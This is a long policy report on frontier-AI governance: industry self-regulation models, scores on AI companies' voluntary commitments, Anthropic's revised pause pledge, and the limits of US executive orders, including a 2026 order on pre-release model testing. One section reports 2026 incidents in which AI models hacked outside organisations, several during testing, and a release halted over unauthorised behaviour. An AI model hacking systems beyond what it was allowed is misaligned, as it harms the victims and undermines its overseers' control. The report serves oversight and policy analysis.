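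The industry later tightened the programme. Its representative replied in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new compulsory security programme included outside verification. King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care. He thinks effective programmes need impartial compliance checks and either pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation.

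### INPO and the nuclear regulator

American nuclear operators built a much stricter system after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) on the recommendation of a panel set up by President Jimmy Carter, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

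INPO evaluates each plant with teams that include staff from other utilities, and gives plants confidential numerical grades. James Ellis, as INPO's chief executive, listed those grades, insurance rates and pressure from the rest of the industry among the ways it holds members to account. According to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, a poor rating can affect both a plant's insurance cover and its premium. Pressure from INPO can also lead a utility to shut a plant or replace its executives. Some members challenged INPO during its first five years, and it responded by taking more authority.

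GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) notes that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities, and the industry had not created it to replace the government's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC must by law check that operators comply with federal safety rules, and it can close a plant. In 1987 it shut Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty in the control room.

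The two bodies could reinforce each other. King and Lenox report that INPO twice passed its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which could then inspect for itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. They quote Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, calling the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In the two-company example, the NRC imposes the fine, and INPO makes it more likely that someone will notice the missing safeguard.

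INPO's record looks good. E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to it and that the country has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told the outlet that INPO's reviews were "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". It is hard to say how much credit INPO deserves, because there are no non-members for comparison and the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident.

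The oil industry considered copying INPO after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the presidential commission on the spill concluded that oil companies, like nuclear utilities, shared a reputation that depended on their worst performer and needed government permission to operate. But nuclear power was simpler to supervise because it involved only 26 utilities at 66 sites. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, told Claims Journal that any new body for the oil industry would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

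Frontier AI companies are also few and share a reputation. However, government regulation limited competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to share what they knew and accept costly safeguards. AI developers compete fiercely, and they do not need a general licence to train a model.

### How AI companies have scored

Researchers have begun to measure how well AI companies keep their promises, although they have no data as good as the chemical industry's emissions reports. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 16 companies that had made the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats.

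The researchers relied only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team then settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI met 25 of the 30 criteria and Apple met four. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%.

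Results varied even more by commitment:

- **Marking AI-generated sound and images:** 92% on average. Half the companies made no models of this kind and got full marks automatically, but the other half still averaged 84%.
- **Rewarding outsiders who report flaws:** 34%, with eight companies on zero.
- **Protecting model weights:** 17%, with 11 companies on zero. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies fit the lower figure.

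Every company published information about what its models could do, which also helps to market them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared information about risks with the government.

These results seem to fit the idea that companies do best on promises that customers can see. But the method favours visible actions. A company that protected its weights well and kept quiet about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. The companies had not promised to publish evidence for most of the commitments, and some commitments made little sense for businesses that mainly use other people's models. The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed anything, since the companies might have done the same without them.

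The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses whether companies' practices are good enough, rather than whether they match a particular promise. Seven experts graded nine companies from A to F on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Company | 2023 commitments met, end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
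|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the index) | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | C− | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Amazon | 67% | Not rated | Not rated |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

Two other Chinese developers, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, received D− both overall and in the framework category, although neither had published a framework. Their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation.

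The experts mainly criticized the published frameworks for sometimes lacking measurable thresholds, independent audits and a clear decision-maker. OpenAI's leaders could overrule its internal safety group. At Google DeepMind it was unclear who, apart from the executives, could stop a release.

The grades involve more judgement than the scores for the White House commitments. Each expert chose how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. The institute also campaigns on the dangers of AI, and one of the seven experts leads a group that lobbies for regulation. These positions could make the marks harsher, but they would not explain the large gap between Anthropic and xAI.

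### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The institute's experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached a danger threshold. The experts called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Anthropic's change attracted the most attention. Since 2023, the company had promised in its policy not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It dropped that promise in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026.

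The old pledge was always conditional. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that originally let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy extended this to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

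Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives competition as the main reason for the change. According to the policy, if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The developer that paused would be in company A's position in the table when B skips the safeguard.

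Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It said it could not tell with confidence when a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. It also said that politicians had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that some of the safeguards might be impossible for any single company to implement. A report by the research organisation RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

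Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, whatever its rivals did. The policy defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic would delay such a model until it could make a strong case that the catastrophic risk was contained, but only while it had a clear lead. If all its rivals with such models had strong safeguards, it would delay until its own safeguards matched theirs. Stronger measures that Anthropic had once presented as its own commitments became recommendations for the whole industry.

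In place of the pledge, Anthropic promised to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering some models that it used only internally. It also promised to set public goals for its safety work, without binding itself to meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of these goals in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons.

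Anthropic mostly reviews its own work under this arrangement. The February policy required an outside review of a risk report only if the report covered a highly capable model and left out important information. In April the company also allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee it, to ask for a review.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to think it better than a promise the company would not keep. They still saw a loss, because a pause would have alarmed governments and the public much more than a report admitting that the risk was too high. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the extra openness.

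### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The hacking incidents began to come to light only weeks after the *AI Safety Index* appeared. The companies' safety frameworks and voluntary testing had not prevented them. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the incidents, which helps show who found and disclosed them.

- **OpenAI:** The AI company Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its own systems in July. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible.
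- **Anthropic:** The company reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its model Claude had hacked three organisations. It announced this on its website on 30 July without naming them.
- **Meta:** In early August Meta's model Muse hacked another company during a test run by an outside firm, Irregular. Meta blamed a mistake in the set-up of the test.
- **Google:** Its model Gemini hacked three companies in May, also during testing. Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal had asked about it.
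- **An unidentified developer:** On 28 September Transluce, an independent research lab, reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It saw similarities with the behaviour of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently blame the company.

Anthropic's case is the best evidence for self-regulation. Its staff looked for a problem in records that outsiders did not have, found one and told the public. The OpenAI and Google cases are less encouraging. A victim noticed the first intrusion before OpenAI announced its role, and four months passed before the public heard about the Gemini case. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents to officials, but the public still depended heavily on voluntary company disclosures, researchers and journalists.

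Companies also gave up some business in response to safety concerns. In late September OpenAI halted the release of its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour. Self-regulation should work this way, with knowledgeable employees warning their managers and the managers listening. But OpenAI made the decision itself and can reverse it.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) set out the company's steps to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The company paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of training for its next one by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

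Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The repairs are reassuring, but the number of problems suggests that a company's earlier checks can miss a lot.

Amodei said that no incident or specific danger had prompted the delay. He presented it as a voluntary attempt to meet a higher standard, and Anthropic's policy had stated since April that the company remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The delay is therefore evidence against the view that a company will never slow down unless its rivals do. In February Anthropic had said it could not promise to act alone, and in the summer both it and OpenAI had supported a pause only if other leading developers stopped too.

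The delay was also expensive. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and considered six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, so it had new investors to satisfy, and they did not seem to mind. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news. If investors and customers reward caution, the safeguard in the two-company example may survive without a fine. But one rise in a share price is weak evidence, and a six-week delay is much easier to bear than an open-ended one.

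Anthropic will judge for itself whether it has done enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei says he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". In the same essay, Amodei asked for a law that would let regulators block a model's release, and even its training or internal use, if they found the risk unacceptable.

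## What an executive order can and cannot do

Amodei wanted Congress to give regulators the power to block a model. A president could not grant that power by executive order, because an order can only delegate or direct the use of powers that the president or an agency already has. Congress has never given the president or any agency a general power to license AI models. Presidents therefore rely on narrower powers, only some of which apply to private labs.

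### Orders, memoranda, proclamations, rules and pledges

In 2025 Trump became the first president since 1952 to sign at least 100 executive orders in a year, according to Good Authority's *Good to know executive orders and their cousins*. Executive orders are one of more than 20 types of presidential directive. The two most common other types are memoranda, which usually go to agencies, and proclamations, which usually address the public.

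The law hardly distinguishes between executive orders and other presidential directives. Justice Department lawyers advised in 2000 that a directive's legal effect depends on its substance, not its title, as Richards explains. In his first term Trump issued two sets of restrictions on foreign travellers as executive orders and a third as a proclamation. The Supreme Court reviewed the third without commenting on the change. A few statutes do require a particular form, and the immigration law behind those restrictions specifies a proclamation.

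The paperwork for orders and memoranda differs more. Under a procedure that John F. Kennedy laid down in 1962, the White House budget office reviews a draft order, Justice Department lawyers check that it is legal, and the Office of the Federal Register corrects typing errors. A president who skips these steps faces no legal consequence. Orders and proclamations must appear in the Federal Register if they have general legal effect, but a memorandum appears there only if the president decides it does. This makes memoranda harder to track, as PBS's *Cheat sheet executive orders memorandums proclamations* points out. Barack Obama issued at least 407 memoranda.

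The Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the president, so an executive order, unlike an agency rule, needs no comment period or published evidence. But to bind companies, a president will often have to direct an agency to make a rule, which takes longer. A White House pledge such as the Accord gives officials no new power.

### Two sources of power and three categories

The Constitution supports orders mainly on military and foreign affairs, and most domestic orders rest on a statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court refused to enforce a memorandum in which George W. Bush had tried to give effect to a ruling of the International Court of Justice, because neither the Constitution nor a statute gave him the power to do so.

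Congress can also approve an order after the president has signed it. In 1923 Warren Harding created a petroleum reserve in Alaska that included land under water, though it was unclear whether any law allowed this. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress had ratified the order when it made Alaska a state. Richards adds that the Court has sometimes treated a mention of an order in a spending law as approval. An AI order of doubtful legality could therefore become lawful if Congress, aware of the order, later funded the work.

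The leading case on the limits of presidential power began in April 1952, during the Korean War, when Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. According to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, he could have used the Taft–Hartley Act to send the strikers back to work for 80 days, but Congress had passed that law over his veto and unions disliked it. While debating that law, Congress had also rejected a proposal to let the government seize factories.

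The Supreme Court ruled against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's duty to carry out the laws did not make him a lawmaker. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential acts into three categories. The AI examples here are invented.

1. **Congress has authorised the act.** The president's power is then at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate. Suppose Congress passed a law letting the president require security tests for models trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, and the president ordered the tests. A developer could win in court only by showing that the order went beyond the law or that the law itself was unconstitutional.
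2. **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the result may depend on events more than on legal theory. Suppose foreign hackers were using a stolen American model to attack hospitals, no statute covered the situation, and the president ordered the developer to give the military the technical details needed to recognise the model. A court might accept the order during the attacks and reject it two years later. Long practice can help too. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a president's power to set aside public land, partly because Congress had tolerated at least 252 earlier orders of that kind. Presidents have no comparable history of giving orders to AI developers.
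3. **Congress has opposed it.** The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" and must come from the Constitution alone. Suppose Congress rejected a licensing scheme for frontier models and passed a law making tests voluntary. A president who then ordered developers to obtain a licence would be in Truman's position and would very probably lose.

Jackson thought his own scheme somewhat over-simplified, and in 1981 the Supreme Court described the categories as points along a spectrum. The outcome of disputes over AI orders will likely depend on which category applies, because presidents have to rely on broad statutes that Congress wrote long before frontier models existed.

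### Which powers reach a private lab

Consider a lab that takes no federal money: no contracts, no grants and no loans.

| What the order does | Main legal source | Does it reach this lab? |
|---|---|---|
| Directs agencies | Article II and each agency's own statutes | Only where an agency already has power over the lab |
| Sets terms for federal purchases | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 | No, unless the lab supplies a federal contractor that passes the terms on |
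| Attaches conditions to grants | The statute behind each grant programme | No |
| Demands information | Defense Production Act of 1950, section 705 | Yes, for purposes connected with national defence |
| Controls exports | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Yes, if it sends controlled technology abroad or shares it with foreign nationals |
| Restricts foreign dealings in an emergency | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | Yes, for property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest |

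Orders that direct agencies can move power between departments. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump allowed the two departments to use certain energy powers independently of each other. These orders can also change how agencies use their powers. Ronald Reagan told agencies to issue rules only if the benefits outweighed the costs, and later presidents kept much of that system. A president worried about AI could tell the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting companies that lie about their safety tests. Those companies would face a greater risk of prosecution under existing law.

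The 1949 procurement statute lets a president set policies for economical and efficient purchasing, and presidents have tried to use it for broader aims. Bill Clinton ordered agencies not to contract with employers who permanently replaced striking workers. A federal appeals court struck down the order in 1996 because it conflicted with labour law. In 2021 Biden required contractors' staff to be vaccinated against covid, and several appeals courts found that he had probably exceeded his authority. A requirement to test the models that the government buys would be easier to defend than one covering everything a supplier does, though neither would bind the lab in the example.

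Grant conditions are riskier for a president because the Constitution gives Congress the power to spend. In 2017 Trump ordered agencies to withhold grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration officers. A federal appeals court held the order unconstitutional in 2018 because Congress had not authorised that condition. By the same reasoning, a president could not make a university's cancer research money depend on its AI safety rules unless the grant statute allowed it.

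Congress defended this power again in 2026. It used a temporary funding law to stop the White House budget office from finalising new grant rules before 11 December, according to The Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026). The rules would have given political appointees more control over grants. Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026) reported that in September the White House also dropped a planned order that would have given appointees a direct role in medical research grants, after senior members of both parties on the spending committees objected.

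#### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is one of the few laws a president can use to compel a lab that wants nothing from the government. Its best-known power lets the president make companies accept and prioritize federal contracts when national defence requires it. In April 2020 Trump used the Act to direct his agriculture secretary to keep meat and poultry plants running during the pandemic.

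Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports and inspect records. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Biden used the Act in 2023 to require reports from companies training the largest models. But section 705 does not let the government stop a release, and the government would struggle to justify questions unconnected to national defence. The Act also let the president requisition property until 1953, when Congress allowed that power to expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

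All but four sections of the Defense Production Act can expire, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) does not list section 705 among the permanent ones. The temporary sections lapsed in 1990–91 and again in October and November 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies could not issue new contracts with priority over other work during the second lapse. An order that relies on section 705 could therefore lose its legal basis without a president revoking it.

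Congress had set the Defense Production Act to expire on 30 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* reported that Trump invoked it again on 22 October to support oil production, which implies that it had been extended. In April, a House committee had voted 41–0 for a bill that would extend the Act until 2031. The bill would also limit the priority power to declared emergencies and disasters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

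#### Export controls and emergency powers

The 2018 export-control statute lets the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The controls apply even to a lab that refuses federal contracts, but they govern who receives the technology and do not set general safety standards for its use in the United States.

The emergency powers Act has a similar limit. The president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. He can then block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. An order could forbid a lab from selling model access to a hostile state's companies. The Act would be a poor basis for stopping an American lab from training a model in Texas for American customers, though government lawyers might argue that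 foreign investors in the lab have an interest in its property.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act did not let Trump impose tariffs. He had relied on the Act's power to "regulate" imports, but six justices decided that this did not include a power to tax them. Three of the six added that Congress would not hand over such an important power in vague words. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. A president who used an old statute to create a national licensing system for AI could expect both objections.

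### Crimes, taxes, money and the courts

A president cannot create a crime. People can go to prison for wilfully breaking an order made under the emergency powers Act, but only because Congress made that an offence. A president cannot create a tax either, so a levy on the computing power that labs use for training would need a statute.

An executive order can assign work to an agency without providing the money to do it. Biden's 2023 order gave many tasks to the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Carl Holshouser, of the trade group TechNet, called $10 million for NIST "inadequate" in Axios' *AI executive order looms over underfunded agencies* (2024). Agencies had permission to hire more AI experts but had to compete with Silicon Valley for them.

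Someone harmed by an executive order can usually ask a court to stop officials from enforcing it. Judges look first at the statute the president relied on. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's third set of travel restrictions because the immigration law gave him very wide discretion. Richards notes that courts may defer less to the president on purely domestic matters, which gives presidents a reason to present AI orders as national security measures.

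Most modern orders end with a clause stating that they create no "right or benefit, substantive or procedural, enforceable at law or in equity". If an order tells the Commerce Department to publish a safety test by 1 March and the department misses the date, neither a citizen nor a lab that wanted to take the test can use the order to sue over the delay. The president can decide whether to reprimand or dismiss the officials responsible.

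The disclaimer does not stop a lab from arguing that the order violates the Constitution or a statute, because the lab's right to sue then comes from a source other than the order. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump's AI EO Will Be DOA in Court* cites such disclaimers to support the claim that executive orders do not bind the public. That is true of orders that only instruct agencies, but an order under the emergency powers Act can bind anyone whose dealings it covers.

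### Publishing code and models

An order that stopped a lab from publishing a model might violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts considered a similar question in the 1990s, when the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a government licence to publish some encryption software online. A federal appeals panel agreed in 1999 that his source code was speech and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court then withdrew that ruling so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing took place.

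A different appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. In 2001 a third agreed but still upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban concerned what the program did, not what it expressed.

The government would probably rely on the DVD case to restrict the release of model weights. People can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but they can learn very little by reading a model's billions of weights. Researchers could reply that they study published weights and need them to check one another's results. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. A ban on publishing a paper about training methods would be much harder to defend than a ban on posting the weights. Either ban would face the same constitutional objection if Congress passed it as a statute.

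Congress also limited what presidents can do under the emergency powers Act by excluding "informational materials" from it. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on that exception when he blocked Trump's ban on new downloads of TikTok.

### Whether agencies do what orders tell them

Agencies do not always carry out the orders that bind them. *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (Lawrence, Cui and Ho, 2023) examines three early federal measures: a 2019 order on American leadership in AI, a 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. The Stanford researchers divided these measures into 45 requirements and searched public sources in late 2022 for evidence that agencies had met each one.

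The researchers could confirm only 11, or roughly a quarter. Agencies had missed seven, and they could not tell what had happened to another 26. These figures add up to 44, but the paper's percentages suggest that the number confirmed should be 12.

The 2019 order required agencies with relevant powers to publish plans for regulating AI. Only five of the 41 agencies the researchers checked had done so. The Energy Department had written "None" in every section of its plan, while the health department had listed 11 statutes it could use. Neither the order nor the official guidance made clear which agencies had to publish plans. The 2020 order required agencies to list their own uses of AI. Of 49 agencies and sub-agencies already known to use it, 23 had published no list.

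Lawrence and colleagues acknowledge the main objections to their count. Agencies may have done some of the work without publishing it, and they may miss just as many deadlines in other fields. The count also gives trivial and important requirements equal weight. Several agencies published their lists after the team released its first findings in December 2022. The researchers blame the missed requirements mainly on a shortage of expertise and leadership, but they accept that agencies may also have taken the 2020 order less seriously because Trump signed it shortly before leaving office.

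Agencies met none of the statute's four deadlines but did better with the deadlines in the orders. The sample is small, but it suggests that turning an order into a law will not help much if the agency still lacks the staff. Clearer instructions may help with both orders and laws. Lawrence told FedScoop that Biden's 2023 order was significantly more specific than the three earlier measures and did more to support the agencies that had to carry it out.

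### How long orders last

Presidents have revoked only about a quarter of all executive orders. That makes orders look more durable than they are, because many stay on the books after they stop mattering. In 1986 Reagan revoked more than 360 at once, all of which the White House called obsolete or inactive. New presidents tend to target a few orders they dislike. Obama rescinded nine of George W. Bush's orders in 2009 and amended four. Congress intervenes even less often. One study that Richards cites suggests it has modified fewer than 4% of orders.

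Researchers know fairly little about why some executive orders survive. *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower 2017) links an order's lifespan both to features fixed when the president signs it and to political conditions that change later. Thrower notes in the Yale Journal on Regulation that a book on executive orders cited her article as one of the only studies of how long orders last.

The average lifespan of executive orders is a poor guide to how long an order will last if the parties disagree about it. Biden's AI order survived for less than 15 months, until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. Revocation does not automatically undo everything that agencies have done under an order. Three days later, Trump signed another order telling officials to review the policies, regulations and other actions that had resulted from Biden's, according to the text on CustomsMobile. An agency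 must still go through the repeal process to undo a final rule.

### Whether speed outweighs fragility

People who favour executive orders can admit that the orders are easily undone and still prefer them to waiting for Congress. Developers release new models every few months. If Congress takes three years to pass a bill, an order that lasts only 15 months can still apply to several generations of models released in the meantime.

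An order can also start a policy that outlasts it. Congress wrote the 2020 requirement that agencies list their uses of AI into law through the defence authorisation act for 2023. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a mathematical model of presidents and interest groups to give a more general reason why such policies can last. A group too weak to get a law passed may gain strength from a friendly president's order, and opposition to the policy may then soften. For example, if an order made agencies buy only independently tested models, the testing firms would have customers to protect and money to lobby the next president.

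An order can be signed quickly but still be slow to take effect. The White House budget office issued its guidance under the 2019 order about 16 months late, which is longer than Biden's order was in force. Companies may also do as little as possible if they expect the next president to revoke their obligations, especially if complying means building secure data centres that will take years to pay for themselves.

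A president can also remove protections as quickly as he can add them. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*, Justice Jackson drew on his own time as a president's legal adviser when he wrote that undefined presidential powers held "practical advantages and grave dangers".

The argument for speed is convincing for work an agency can finish within one presidency, such as testing a model, collecting reports after an attack or drafting a technical standard. It is much weaker when the government wants a lab to spend heavily on precautions that must stay in place for a decade. The lab then needs to know that the rules will survive the next election and that its rivals will still face the same costs, and a president cannot promise that without Congress.

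## The AI executive orders of 2023 to 2026

Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, required developers of the largest models to report to the government. Trump revoked it on taking office, ending that requirement. In June 2026, he issued Executive Order 14409, under which developers can let the government test their models before release. His orders on state AI laws (Executive Order 14365) and on AI in federal science (the Genesis Mission) do not set safety rules for frontier developers.

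### Executive Order 14110

Biden's order of 30 October 2023 covered subjects from immigration to housing, but the duties for frontier developers took up only a few paragraphs of section 4.2. These directed the Commerce Secretary to require reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", broadly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health.

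A company can't easily tell in advance whether a model will fit that description. The order therefore used computing power as a provisional test, with thresholds that Commerce could change:

- **General models:** more than 10²⁶ operations in training. An operation is a single calculation, such as multiplying two numbers, and 10²⁶ is a one followed by 26 zeros.
- **Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA:** more than 10²³ operations, a thousand times fewer.
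- **Computing clusters:** a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second, in machines that share a data centre and exchange data at more than 100 gigabits per second.

The cluster threshold corresponded to roughly 100,000 of the Nvidia H100 chips then in common use. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold for models, in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, and at 40% of the maximum speed it would take about 29 days.

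No general model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have passed 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates suggest that the first to do so was xAI's Grok 3, which came out four weeks after Trump revoked the order. The threshold for biological models was lower, and ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, passed it with about 10²⁴ operations.

A developer above the threshold had to report on its current and planned training and how it protected that work from interference. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how it guarded them, and how the model had performed in safety tests. These tests included checks of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or find and exploit software flaws. Owners of large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power.

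These duties began when a developer planned its training run, so they also covered models it never released. But they only required developers to report, and a developer did not need the government's approval to train, use or release a model, whatever the tests had found. Until NIST had written guidance on testing, a developer had to report test results only if it had run relevant tests.

The companies' legal duty to answer came from section 705 of the Defense Production Act, not from the order itself. Critics, including some Republican politicians and trade groups, argued that Congress had not meant a law on defence production to support routine supervision of commercial software. No court settled the question before the order ended.

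### What agencies completed

In January 2024 the White House announced that Commerce had used the Defense Production Act to obtain information from developers of the most powerful systems. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024. Companies would have reported every quarter, and the bureau expected no more than about 15 to pass the thresholds. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but raised the data speed in the test for computing clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump took office.

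Agencies finished many of their other tasks. In October 2024 the White House reported that they had completed more than 100 on schedule. The White House was assessing its own administration, but Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, also found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and staffing requirements it examined. That is far better than the record Lawrence and colleagues found for the three earlier AI measures, though these 13 requirements were a small part of a very long order.

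NIST published guidance on the risks of generative AI in July 2024. A month later its AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing or include every frontier developer. The agreements were voluntary and, unlike the reporting duty, did not depend on Biden's order staying in force.

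### Revocation and Executive Order 14179

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of his predecessor's directives. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to suspend or rescind any measures taken under Biden's order that conflicted with his new policy of sustaining American "global AI dominance". Trump's order also gave White House advisers 180 days to write an AI action plan, which they published in July 2025. It set no thresholds for models and no duties for developers.

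### The draft that Trump refused to sign

The White House changed course in 2026, apparently because frontier models were getting better at hacking, as Crowell & Moring note. A draft order in May would have given the government access to the most capable models for up to 90 days before developers shared them with other partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

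Trump called off the planned signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. For several days, the draft seemed to have been abandoned. In *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, the blogger thezvi describes a widespread belief that the investor David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, had blocked it with help from Elon Musk and others. But on 2 June Trump signed a version with a limit of 30 days.

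The cut matters a good deal in this industry. Amodei later called a six-week delay substantial, and 90 days is more than twice that. The one other notable change BGR found was that the order's main authors must also consult the Commerce Secretary. Commerce houses CAISI, the government's most experienced tester of frontier models, but the department still has only an advisory role, and the intelligence and security agencies make the main decisions.

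### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Most of the order concerns the government's own work. Agencies must strengthen their computer systems, and the Attorney General must give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to hack. Section 3 covers frontier developers. In the text on the White House website, it works as follows:

1. **Officials write a classified test.** The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency had 60 days to develop a way of measuring how well models can carry out cyber operations. They also had to choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
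2. **The director of the NSA decides which models are covered.** The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems. Its director must consult White House and cybersecurity officials first.
3. **A developer may ask whether its model is covered.** It can do this while the model is still under development.
4. **The developer may give the government access.** This can last for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the company's secrets.
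5. **The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.** These partners get the model early so they can use it to protect critical infrastructure.
6. **The section creates no licence.** Nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for developing or releasing a model.

The reason for early access is that a model skilled at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. An electricity company that gets the model a month before the public can look for flaws in its own systems and repair them before criminals find them.

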